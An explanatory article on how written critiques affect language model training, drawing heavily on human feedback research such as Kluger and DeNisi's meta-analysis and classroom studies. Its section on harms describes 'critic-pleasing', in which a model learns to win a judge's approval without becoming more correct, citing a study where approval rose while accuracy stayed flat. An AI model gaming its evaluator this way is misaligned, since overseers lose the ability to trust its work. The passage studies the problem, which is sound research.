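# When critique in natural language helps or harms a model being trained

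## What a critique is and how a model can be trained on one

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Developers first set the weights by having the network predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then adjust the weights in a second phase, called post-training, so that the model answers questions, writes code and follows instructions well.

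Post-training usually relies on example answers and scores, but developers increasingly add critiques. A critique is a written comment on a model's output. Its writer, the critic, can be a person, a second model, the model itself, or a tool such as a compiler that returns an error message.

A comment can hold far more information than a score, but research on people gives some reason to doubt that it will help more. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a review of education research for developers of language models, cites a 1996 analysis by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi in which feedback lowered learners' performance in 38% of cases. Models learn differently from people, so the figure can't be applied to them directly, but a developer still needs a way to tell which comments make a model better and which make it worse.

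### Policies, rewards and gradient updates

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. A model is asked for the net change and answers zero. The correct answer is a 4% fall, because a price of 100 rises to 120, and the 20% cut then takes off 24, leaving 96.

The model gives each possible output a probability, so the phrase "the model's answer" is slightly misleading. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. The policy might give "zero" a probability of 0.7 and "minus 4%" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other answers. Training on this question works if it moves probability from the first answer to the second, and it works well if it also moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones on questions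 that were not in the training data.

Training changes a model's probabilities through gradient updates. A gradient shows how a tiny change in each weight would alter some quantity, such as the probability of "minus 4%". An update moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises that quantity, and training repeats this many times. The comment or score behind a step affects the network only by slightly changing its weights and is not stored separately.

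Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate outputs that developers supply, by raising the probability of each token in them. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own outputs instead. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, while reinforcement learning teaches it what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid. The book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* adds that developers normally leave the prompt out of the calculation, so that only the tokens of the response drive the update. A model trained this way with a critique in the prompt therefore learns to produce the response that follows the critique, rather than to write critiques.

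In reinforcement learning the model produces several outputs, and a grader gives each a reward, a number that training tries to raise. The update has a simple core, which Lambert writes in roughly this form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $A$, measures how good output $y$ was compared with the average. The second is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. Training therefore makes $y$ more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

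Suppose the model answers the price question ten times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.2, so each right answer has an $A$ of 0.8 and each wrong one an $A$ of −0.2. Training then makes "minus 4%" more likely. But if all ten answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every $A$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn to critiques because these rewards carry so little information. A right-or-wrong reward provides one bit per attempt and doesn't show what went wrong. A full demonstration provides much more information but is expensive to collect. A critique falls between the two in both information and expense.

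### Critique in the prompt and critique in the weights

A developer can use a critique in two quite different ways. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by when the critique takes effect.

The first use comes while the model is answering. The model drafts an answer, the critic comments, and the software adds the comment to the prompt before the model tries again. The second answer may be much better, but the weights haven't changed, so the next user who asks about a price that rises and falls gets an answer from the same policy, which still gives "zero" a probability of 0.7. A system can also save comments as notes and add them to later prompts, which extends the effect to several tasks without changing the weights. The second use is in training, where the critique influences gradient updates and so changes the answers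 to all later prompts.

The same comment can be used both to revise an answer and to train the model. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the fix. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed runs and fine-tune the model on them.

Song and colleagues put the difference in symbols. The model gets a prompt $x_0$ and produces a first answer $y_0$, and the critic writes a critique $c_0$. The software joins all three into a longer prompt $x_1$, and the model produces a second answer $y_1$. The weights don't change, but $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)$ are different distributions over answers, and a model can answer well from $x_1$ but poorly from $x_0$. A user who asks a new question gets an answer from $\pi(\cdot \mid x_0)$. The expected reward of that distribution is the model's first-attempt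 performance, or how well it does without a critique, and is the usual test of whether the model has learned anything.

Transferring the benefit of a critique from $x_1$ back to $x_0$ requires a training method designed for that purpose. One such method is self-distillation, which trains the model to match, without seeing the critique, what it produces when it does see it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) does this with written feedback such as the output of a code environment.

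### Six critiques of one answer

Here are six comments that a critic might write about the answer "zero".

| Kind of critique | Example |
|---|---|
| Task-level: verdict | "Incorrect." |
| Task-level: corrected answer | "The net change is minus 4%." |
| Task-level: explanation of the error | "The two changes multiply. 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so they do not cancel." |
| Process-level | "Before you combine percentages, note which base each one applies to." |
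| Self-regulation | "Test your answer on a price of 100 before you give it." |
| Evaluative | "This is weak work." |

A task-level critique is about whether the answer is right, what is wrong with it, and what the right answer would be. A process-level critique is about the steps or method that produced the answer, and a self-regulation critique is about how the learner checks its own work. An evaluative critique is praise, blame or an overall judgement with no indication of what to change. These four types are adapted from the four levels of feedback that the education researchers Hattie and Timperley described in 2007.

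These comments differ in how much they leave the model to work out and in how widely they apply. The corrected answer leaves nothing to work out about this price, but it is nearly useless for a wage that rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, where the answer is minus 1%. The process-level comment applies to both the price and the wage, but it contains neither answer, and a model that cannot identify the two bases gains nothing from it. The suggestion to test the answer on a price of 100 applies even more widely, since trying a concrete number exposes many kinds of arithmetic mistake. "Weak work" gives less information than even the verdict, because a critic might write it about a correct answer with a clumsy explanation.

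The six also overlap, which makes them hard to compare. Anyone who has the explanation can work out the corrected answer, and from that the verdict. An experiment therefore has to add one element at a time. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) uses this kind of design to study people learning to write equations. One group saw whether their equation was right, along with their own answer and the correct equation. A second group also saw a ready-made explanation and a labelled diagram. Any difference between those groups comes from the added material, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagram.

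Outside such experiments, critiques usually mix several kinds of feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) sorted the comments that a language model wrote on 70 students' answers to four statistics problems, using categories close to those in the table. About 90% of the comments included a right-or-wrong judgement, 60% included something about process, and 21% included advice on monitoring one's own work. Right-or-wrong judgements took up only 13% of the text, however, and feedback on process took up 16%. A developer who trains a model on comments like these and sees an improvement does not yet know which kind of feedback caused it. Borges and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work on language models for often treating an instruction on how to proceed and a clarification of the task as the same thing.

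### Three ways a critique can do harm

A critique most plainly harms a model when the model does worse than it would have done without one. For example, a model told only that "zero" is incorrect might drop a nearly sound line of reasoning and settle on plus 4%. To detect this harm, a developer needs to compare the model's score after the critique with its score after a second try without one. The score before the critique is the wrong baseline because models often improve just by trying again.

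In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) compared retrying with and without critique. They gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 20.7 percentage points when the models retried with no critique, by 24.7 when each model critiqued itself, and by 36.9 with the best available critic for each model. Retrying alone thus gave more than half the gain seen with the best critics, so comparing accuracy only before and after critique would overstate the critics' effect.

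*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar control on tasks that require reasoning from specialist material. It reports how many of the requirements failed in a first attempt were met in a later one. Fresh, independent attempts met 36.5% of them. Attempts that followed a bare verdict met 34.4%, so the verdict didn't help, though the difference is too small to count as harm. When the critic could see the grading criteria, the figure was 73.8%. Without the independent attempts for comparison, the bare verdict would appear to have fixed a third of the failures.

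*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models' rewrites of answers with and without the feedback that users had given in conversation, and the larger model's rewrites were better without it. All three of these results concern critique in the prompt. For critique in training, the matching control is a second copy of the model trained on the same tasks with only the reward.

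A different harm is that the model improves only while the critique is present. It answers "minus 4%" when the comment about bases is in its prompt, but goes back to "zero" when the comment is removed. Song and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model with eight billion parameters (weights) on pairs of attempts with a critique in between. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its first-attempt accuracy was 0.352, against 0.373 for a copy trained on single attempts with a reward and no critique. On shortest-path puzzles, the figures were 0.384 and 0.385. One reason to expect this is that the critique enters only the prompt for the second attempt, so the model still has only a numerical reward to learn from on its first.

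Self-distillation from the same critic's comments brought first-attempt accuracy to 0.802 and 0.830, so the critiques themselves were not the problem. The pattern also did not hold on a third puzzle, which involves grids of ones and zeros. There, the model trained on pairs of attempts reached a first-attempt accuracy of 0.950, compared with 0.125 for the copy trained on single attempts.

This harm has to be measured by first-attempt performance. Second-attempt scores can't reveal it because they measure how well the model uses a critique, a skill that doesn't help when there is no critique. *MulFeRL* (2026), which trains models on verbal feedback over several turns, tests first attempts by default, with a single pass and no outside feedback. Whether dependence on a critique is a problem depends on the use. A programming model will usually have error messages available when it works, so skill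 at using them is worth having in its own right.

The last harm is critic-pleasing, in which the model learns to win more of the critic's approval without improving its work, or while making it worse. In the price example, the model might keep answering "zero" but learn to support it with a tidy derivation, which the critic passes, claiming that equal and opposite changes cancel. Testing first attempts does not expose this if the critic also grades them. Detecting it requires comparing the critic's approval with a check that does not involve the critic.

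In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it towards the answers it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the key, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's tendency to over-approve hardly changed. This suggests that rewarding the judge's approval caused the increase in over-approval.

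This result has two limitations. The judge only accepted or rejected answers, without writing comments, and Zhou deliberately held accuracy down with an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When models could reason first, the gap between approval and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.09 to 0.13. This is because a judge can give undeserved credit only to wrong answers, so the gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A model therefore has the most room to win undeserved approval on problems it mostly fails, which are also the problems where a developer is most likely to want a critic.

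## Feedback intervention theory: why feedback often makes people do worse

The 38% figure comes from *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), in which Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi reviewed the history of research on feedback, combined the results of 131 papers and proposed a theory to explain them. They define a feedback intervention as an action by someone else that gives a person information about how well they did a task. Grades, scores on a screen, detailed comments and praise all count.

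Many psychologists at the time believed that feedback almost always helped. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short summary of their work, Kluger and DeNisi trace this belief mainly to two psychologists. One was Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect held that rewards strengthen the behaviour that precedes them and punishments weaken it. If praise works like a reward and criticism like a punishment, both should improve performance. But Thorndike noticed that school grades could hinder learning, and suggested this was because they are vague and compare pupils with one another.

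The other was R. B. Ammons, who reviewed fifty years of studies in 1956 and concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. Some of those studies involved a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Ammons reported that the device usually improved learning, but left out its inventor's finding that it made students learn less Russian vocabulary. Ammons also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

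### The average gain and the spread around it

Kluger and DeNisi's 131 papers contained 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not, with 12,652 participants in all. To put the comparisons on one scale, they converted each into an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with feedback} - \text{average without feedback}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

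The mean effect size was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who did not. A teacher or manager who knew only this number would have good reason to give more feedback.

However, the effects varied far more than chance would predict. Small studies give different results even when feedback has the same effect in all of them, but Kluger and DeNisi calculated that this would produce a variance of about 0.09, and they observed 0.97. Of the results, 38% were below zero, compared with the 9% or so expected if every study had a true effect of 0.41 and differed from the others only by chance. Subtracting the chance variance leaves 0.88, and a bell curve with that variance and a mean of 0.41 still has about a third of its area below zero. Chance therefore explains few of the negative results, and in many of these studies feedback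 really did make people do worse.

The 607 effects are less independent than this calculation assumes. Each paper supplied between four and five on average, and the typical participant was counted almost twice in the 23,663 observations. The exact share of negative effects might differ in another collection of studies, but the gap between 0.09 and 0.97 is much too wide for this overlap to explain.

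### Five assumptions about attention

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, which they call feedback intervention theory, makes five assumptions:

1. People regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard.
2. Goals and standards form a hierarchy.
3. Attention is limited, and only the gaps between feedback and standard that receive attention affect behaviour.
4. Attention normally rests at a middle level of the hierarchy.
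5. Feedback moves attention, and affects behaviour by doing so.

Suppose a student aims for 80% on a weekly vocabulary test and gets 60%. Under the theory, she can respond to the gap in four ways. She can change her behaviour, for example by studying harder. She can lower her standard to 60%. She can abandon the standard and stop caring about the test. Or she can reject the feedback, perhaps because she thinks the test was unfair. Only the change in behaviour is likely to raise next week's mark. According to Kluger and DeNisi (1996), people tend to choose extra effort when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they can reach it.

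A mark above the target also creates a gap. If the student gets 95%, she might raise her target and keep working, or decide to study less. Marks above or below the target can therefore either increase or reduce effort, depending on which response the person chooses.

The hierarchy in the second assumption has three levels. Attention normally rests on the middle level, task motivation, where the student thinks about the test and tries to close the gap by working harder. The level below, task learning, concerns the details of how to do the task, such as which words she confuses and whether her flashcards are helping. The top level, which Kluger and DeNisi call meta-task processes, includes thoughts about the self. Here the student wonders whether the mark means that she is bad at languages, or what her classmates will think.

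The theory's main prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention up this hierarchy, away from the task and towards the self. Thoughts about the self use mental resources that the task needs and bring emotions that can interfere with the work. Simple tasks are an exception. Attention to the self might even help with them, much as people often do easy things faster when someone is watching.

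Moving attention down to the details helps if the student has enough information to find a better method, but otherwise she may replace a working method with a worse one. A person with a well-practised skill, such as a fast typist, may also slow down by thinking about each movement.

### Which features of feedback predicted its effect

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi looked for features of the feedback, the task and the setting that went with larger or smaller effects. Researchers call such features moderators. These are the mean effect sizes for six of them:

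| Moderator | Mean $d$ when present or high | Mean $d$ when absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback reports progress since earlier trials | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Feedback is discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task complexity | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Most of these results fit the theory. The correct solution gives people information they can use at the level of task learning. A progress report compares people's work with their own earlier work, which keeps their attention on the task. Discouragement, praise and threats to self-esteem draw attention to the self, and all were associated with weaker effects.

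People who received praise did slightly better on average than people who received no feedback, with an effect of 0.09, but they gained much less than people whose feedback contained no praise. Among the six moderators, only discouragement had an average effect below zero.

On complex tasks, feedback had almost no average effect. According to the theory, these tasks need more of the mental resources that thoughts about oneself use up. Kluger and DeNisi add that feedback works better on familiar tasks, and conclude that it does the least for the people who probably need it most. They admit that they have no theory of what makes tasks different, and can't say, for instance, why feedback on tennis should work differently from feedback on managing employees.

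Part of the difficulty may be that an intervention can help one part of a task and hurt another. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment in which people saw three lights and had to touch the one farthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands faster but took slightly longer to start moving, although the delay was not statistically significant. A single overall score would combine the two effects and could hide both. The experiment tested the effect of an observer rather than feedback, so it only illustrates how feedback might have mixed effects.

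None of the moderators explains much of the variation by itself. The largest difference in the table, between simple and complex tasks, is 0.52. If half of all studies had an average effect of 0.55 and the other half 0.03, that difference would produce a variance of about 0.07, out of the 0.97 observed. Someone who knew a task was simple could better estimate the average effect of feedback on it, but could still be badly wrong about a particular case.

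### Why praise and criticism did not differ on average

The most obvious possible moderator is the sign of the feedback, meaning whether it tells people that they succeeded or failed. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found that sign appeared to predict the effect of feedback only when they included the studies of one author. A real effect of sign should also have appeared in everyone else's studies. A researcher tends to use similar procedures across many experiments. If those procedures produce unusually strong effects and mostly use one sign, sign will appear to matter in the combined data even if something else in the procedures is responsible.

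People may still react differently to success and failure. In their 1998 summary, Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback affects both how good people feel and how aroused they are. The further their result is above the standard, the better they feel and the more their thoughts wander from the task. Arousal depends only on the size of the gap between the result and the standard, so results far above and far below the standard both raise arousal and make people think more about the task. These reactions could affect performance differently. For example, pleasant feelings might help with creative work, while arousal might impair it. If so, the same good news could help with one task and hurt with another, and the differences might cancel out over many studies. Kluger and DeNisi present this as a first explanation that still needs testing.

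Later evidence from sport is less even. *'Good job!' The impact of positive and negative feedback on performance* (Goller and Späth, 2023) tested several of the theory's predictions on 13,075 dives by 434 athletes from 54 countries. In competitive diving, seven judges rate each dive, and the two highest and two lowest ratings are discarded. Suppose the ratings are 6.5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7.5 and 8. The three that count are all 7, so the 7.5 and the 8 don't affect the score, but they show the diver that some judges liked the dive better. Goller and Späth treated such differences as positive feedback, and the corresponding differences at the low end as negative feedback. They argue that the discarded ratings can affect the next dive only through motivation, because these ratings change neither the score nor the diver's knowledge of how to dive.

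The researchers used Kluger and DeNisi's theory to predict that both kinds of feedback would improve the next dive. They argued that a professional can always set a higher goal after positive feedback. For negative feedback, they assumed that professionals' self-confidence is fairly stable. Positive feedback did improve the next dive, even when athletes received it repeatedly, and it helped more when the dive was more important. Negative feedback had no effect on average, although more experienced athletes did benefit from it. Supplementary data on 4,529 ski jumps gave the same main results. Whether feedback is positive or negative therefore seems to matter in at least some settings, but the study covers only professionals doing a well-practised task, and feedback that contains no advice.

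### Feedback as a crutch

Most of the theory concerns motivation, but Kluger and DeNisi (1996) also discuss ways feedback can interfere with learning. One is that learners come to rely on it. A person who is told after every step whether it was right can do well by following these messages, without learning to do the task alone. Performance is then high during practice but drops when the feedback stops. Researchers who measure performance only while people are receiving feedback would conclude that the feedback worked.

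Their example is an experiment in *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, for which Carroll and Kay (1988) built four training versions of a commercial word processor. Each version allowed only one path through the program's functions so that beginners could not get lost. The versions differed in how they prompted users, gave feedback and corrected errors. Overall, people who used the training versions got started more easily than people who learned on the commercial program. But those who trained with both prompts and feedback did relatively badly on later transfer tasks, which required them to apply what they had learned to new work. A version that gave prompts and corrected errors automatically was particularly efficient for initial training.

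Kluger and DeNisi attribute the result to users relying on messages that later disappeared. Carroll and Kay suggest instead that too much information during training may hide how the steps of a task fit together. A trainer could address overreliance by withdrawing feedback gradually, but if the problem is too much information, the trainer should give less of it from the start. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that feedback alone was responsible, because the weak group received prompts as well.

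There is also evidence for the crutch effect beyond this experiment. Kluger and DeNisi note that other reviewers have found that feedback can harm the learning of motor skills and judgement tasks.

### Learning what earns approval

Feedback can also prompt learners to look for a better method by forming hypotheses about what they did right or wrong and testing them. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) point out that these hypotheses may be about how to get positive feedback rather than how to do the task.

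A manager might praise one of a trainee's reports and criticise the next without giving reasons. If the praised report had a better argument but was also longer and agreed with the manager's own view, the trainee can't tell which difference explains the praise. If she decides it was the length, her reports will get longer without getting better. If she correctly decides it was the agreement, she will get more praise while her advice becomes less useful. This second outcome resembles critic-pleasing in a model, because she has learned what her manager likes but not how to write better reports.

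Accurate feedback can also mislead learners. In some judgement tasks, people predict an uncertain outcome from several clues, as a doctor does when estimating how a disease will progress. Even the best possible rule will sometimes be wrong, so a learner who is told only that a prediction was wrong may abandon a good rule. More feedback of this kind gives the learner more chances to make that mistake.

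### Later tests of attention to the self

Tests of the theory's central claim, that feedback does harm by drawing attention to the self, have had mixed results. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reported five studies with 1,674 participants. People answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they were right, so "incorrect" revealed the correct answer as fully as "correct" did. Yet on a later test, people had learned less from being told they were wrong. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens people's view of themselves, which makes them stop paying attention. This is close to what Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts.

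A later *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that the scoring of their main task could have produced the difference. People who learn nothing from the feedback may give an answer consistent with their first one, which is scored as correct after success and wrong after failure. If 40% of people in each group remember the right answer and everyone else repeats their first choice, the success group will score 100% and the failure group 40%, although both have learned the same amount. This could also explain the result for other people's failures, since someone who only watches has no earlier answer to repeat.

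Other researchers have replicated the effect but have had trouble confirming its cause. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants. Three changed the focus of the message, for example from "you answered incorrectly" to "the answer was incorrect", but people still learned less from failure. If attention to the self were the main cause, we might expect a message about the task to reduce the harm, though a small change in wording may be too weak to redirect attention. In *Failure to learn from failure is mitigated*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) argue that the harm depends on conditions that can be changed, and point to research in schools and workplaces where failure led to more learning than success.

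Kluger and DeNisi expected feedback from a computer to work better than feedback from a person, because another person's judgement draws more attention to the self. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (2026), a randomised comparison of AI-generated and teachers' feedback on students' writing, instead found that the two were equally effective for writing performance and that the AI's feedback was less motivating.

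The evidence better supports Kluger and DeNisi's practical advice to combine feedback with clear goals so that people think about the task. *The moderating effect of performance feedback* describes four experiments that used priming, in which cues bring a goal to mind without anyone stating it. In one, researchers primed some participants with effective performance and others with ineffective performance, then gave them positive feedback, negative feedback or none. Among people primed with effective performance, both positive and negative feedback improved results. Some of the feedback was invented, so people who received it could not have improved by learning from its content.

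### Evidence from health care

The largest body of later experiments comes from medicine, where hospitals and health services often measure how well doctors follow professional standards and then show them the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) reviews 292 randomised trials of this practice. In the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the standard by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The median gain was only 2.7 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6, so at least a quarter of the measured outcomes showed no improvement or got worse. The 1996 data also had a positive average and a wide spread.

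Some details are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Building theories of knowledge translation interventions*, a paper on how to change medical practice, uses the theory to warn that comparing doctors with their peers might be exactly the wrong thing to do. Doctors who compare badly may dismiss the data to protect their self-esteem, and those who compare well may see no reason to improve. But Cochrane found larger effects when feedback compared professionals with top performers or a benchmark, and in trials that directly tested feedback with and without peer comparison, feedback with it did better. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference, possibly because top performers provide a clear goal, which the theory says should help, while people mostly learn from an average where they rank.

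Professionals who performed worse at the start also improved more, whereas Kluger and DeNisi concluded that those most in need of feedback gain least. The two findings may concern different kinds of need. A doctor who orders too many tests usually knows how to order fewer and may only need a reason, while a beginner on a complex task doesn't yet know what to do. Feedback also worked better when it came with a specific plan for improvement. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers, but this comes from comparing different trials, and those that repeated feedback may have differed in other ways.

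These trials also provide less evidence about the theory than their number suggests, because few were designed with any theory in mind. *A systematic review of the use of theory in randomized controlled trials* examined the 140 trials in an earlier edition of the Cochrane review. Only 20 reported using a theory, and only 13 used one to design the feedback.

### What the 1996 data cannot separate

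The moderator results in the 1996 paper have a similar weakness. Kluger and DeNisi compared studies that others had designed for other purposes, and the moderators are correlated. Discouraging feedback, for instance, usually threatens self-esteem as well. The difference of 0.47 between discouraging and other feedback may therefore reflect the discouragement, the threat, or some other feature that these studies share. For the same reason, the figures in the table can't be added together to estimate the gain from removing both praise and threat. Isolating the effect of praise would take an experiment that adds only praise.

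Only six of the 607 effects concerned process feedback, meaning feedback on how a person did the task rather than on the result. That was too few for Kluger and DeNisi to test whether process feedback works better. Their theory suggests that it might, because comments on method direct attention to the details of the task, but the evidence has to come from other research, including later meta-analyses of classroom studies.

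## What classroom studies say about kinds of feedback

Kluger and DeNisi explained the effects of feedback by where it directs a person's attention. *The Power of Feedback* (2007) proposed a model for schools that starts from what the feedback is about. Its authors, Hattie and Timperley, argue that feedback is meant to close the gap between what a pupil can do now and a goal, and that it works when it answers three questions: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?"

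Suppose a class's goal is to write stories that create a mood. A teacher can answer "Where am I going?" by explaining that the reader should feel uneasy before anything happens, and "How am I going?" by pointing out that the opening does this but the next page only lists events. For "Where to next?", she might suggest slowing that page down and describing the sounds in the house. Hattie and Timperley complain that pupils with this goal often get comments on spelling, presentation and length instead, which may be accurate but don't help them create a mood.

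### Four levels, and why feedback on the self ranks last

Feedback can answer the three questions at any of the model's four levels, which roughly match the task-level, process-level, self-regulation and evaluative critiques in the price example. In a classroom, "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles" is feedback on the task. Advice on revising descriptive words so that readers catch the nuances is feedback on the process. At the self-regulation level, a teacher might remind a pupil that she knows what the opening of an argument needs and suggest that she check her first paragraph for it. At the level of the self, a teacher might say "You are a great student."

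Hattie and Timperley rank feedback on the self lowest, mainly because it contains so little information. "You are a great student" answers none of the three questions and gives a pupil nothing to act on. It also draws attention away from the task, and pupils interpret it according to how they see themselves and how they want others to see them. A teenager whose friends look down on schoolwork may experience public praise as a punishment. Hattie and Timperley also say that mixing praise with a correction, as in "Good boy, that is correct", weakens the correction. They make a partial exception for praise that names what the pupil did well, because it contains some information about the work.

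In experiments from around 1980, older students took praise for a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* later found no evidence for this effect in two preregistered experiments with 437 children. In a virtual classroom, a teacher praised the child, a classmate, both or neither after equal performances.

Hattie and Timperley consider feedback on process and self-regulation powerful for deep understanding. They think task-level feedback rarely leads pupils to better strategies, but is powerful when it does. In one study they cite, pupils improved only on the questions they had received feedback on.

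The evidence for the bottom of this ranking is stronger than the evidence for the top. Hattie and Timperley support ranking praise low with an average effect of 0.14 across eleven meta-analyses. But their tables group the other results under headings such as cues, rewards and corrective feedback, which don't match the four levels. They rank process feedback above task feedback based on a few individual studies and a theoretical argument.

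### Why the average fell from 0.79 to 0.48

Hattie and Timperley reported an average effect size of 0.79 for classroom feedback, about twice the typical effect of the influences on achievement that Hattie had compared. They drew this figure from at least twelve earlier meta-analyses, but it is unclear how they calculated it, because the averages they list for those meta-analyses have a simple mean of about 0.53.

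Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the individual studies behind 32 meta-analyses and collected 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48.

The most extreme values came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward for schoolwork. Four effects in it were attributed to a single study. The largest, 11.98, would put the average pupil in one group almost twelve standard deviations above the average pupil in the other. The original study didn't report standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where the number came from.

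Removing outliers explains only a small part of the fall from 0.79. The earlier method gave every meta-analysis the same weight and counted a study again each time it appeared in another meta-analysis. Wisniewski and colleagues counted each study once and gave more weight to precise results. They think most of the fall came from leaving out studies that lacked usable data, took place outside education or did not measure learning. Their choice of statistical model can't explain the fall, since the main alternative would have given an even lower average of 0.41.

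Even the average effect of 0.48 is probably too high. It combines controlled studies, which compare pupils who received feedback with pupils who did not, and pre-post studies, which test the same pupils before and after. In a pre-post study, anything the pupils would have learned anyway counts as an effect of feedback. The average was 0.63 in pre-post studies and 0.42 in controlled ones. Including pre-post studies may also help explain why only 17% of effects were negative, compared with Kluger and DeNisi's 38%.

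There were also signs of publication bias. Researchers check for it with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against the study's size. Small studies scatter more widely around the average than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel will be partly empty. Wisniewski and colleagues found a lopsided funnel for journal articles but not for dissertations, which students have to submit whatever they find. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations.

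### Does process feedback work best?

Wisniewski and colleagues also compared three types of feedback. The last column gives the confidence interval, which is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well.

| Type of feedback | Effects | Mean $d$ | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
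| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

An effect of 0.99 means that the average pupil with high-information feedback did better than about 84% of pupils without it. Even combined with Hattie and Timperley's ranking, this figure doesn't show that comments on process work best, because the high-information category doesn't isolate them. Wisniewski and colleagues define the category in their method section as corrective feedback plus information on self-regulation, but in their discussion they say it covers task, process and sometimes self-regulation. Under either definition, these pupils also learned whether they were right and what the right answer was.

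The coding adds further uncertainty because Wisniewski and colleagues assigned studies to types by reading their abstracts, which often leave out exactly what the teacher wrote. Only 319 of the 959 effects have a type. As with Kluger and DeNisi's moderators, the differences between types may also reflect other features of the studies, such as the pupils' ages, the subjects taught or the research designs. The table is good evidence that feedback with more information tends to work better than a reward or a bare correction, but it can't show that process feedback works better than a good explanation of the error.

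The effects of high-information feedback also vary widely, and chance does not explain about 74% of that variation. Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, describe how the field has shifted its focus from the features of a message to what learners do with it. In their model, a learner has to notice the feedback, read it, understand it and accept it before acting on it, and the process can fail at any of these steps. For example, a child who is anxious about mathematics may stop paying attention to the same correction that helps a confident classmate.

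### Verdicts, correct answers and explanations

Software makes it easier to study narrower kinds of feedback because it can give every student the same message. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015) combined 70 effects from 40 studies. The average effect was 0.05 for telling students only whether they were right, 0.32 for giving the correct answer, and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. The advantage of elaborated feedback was greatest for higher-order learning, which requires more than remembering facts.

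Verdicts, correct answers and explanations of an error are all task-level feedback, so much of the difference between weak and strong feedback could arise within that level. But "elaborated" feedback is a broad category. *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, an analysis of 46 studies, divides it into explanations, worked examples, and a group of hints, guidance and cues. A hint about how to proceed is closer to process feedback. The figure of 0.49 doesn't show how much each type contributes.

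Single experiments don't always reproduce the pattern. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues, 2012) randomly assigned students at a Dutch higher education institute to three groups. Two received the correct answer with an explanation, either immediately or after a delay, and students in the third were only told, after a delay, whether their answers were right. The type of feedback had no significant effect on final test scores. This result is compatible with a modest average benefit, since individual effects in the 2015 meta-analysis ranged from −0.78 to 2.29.

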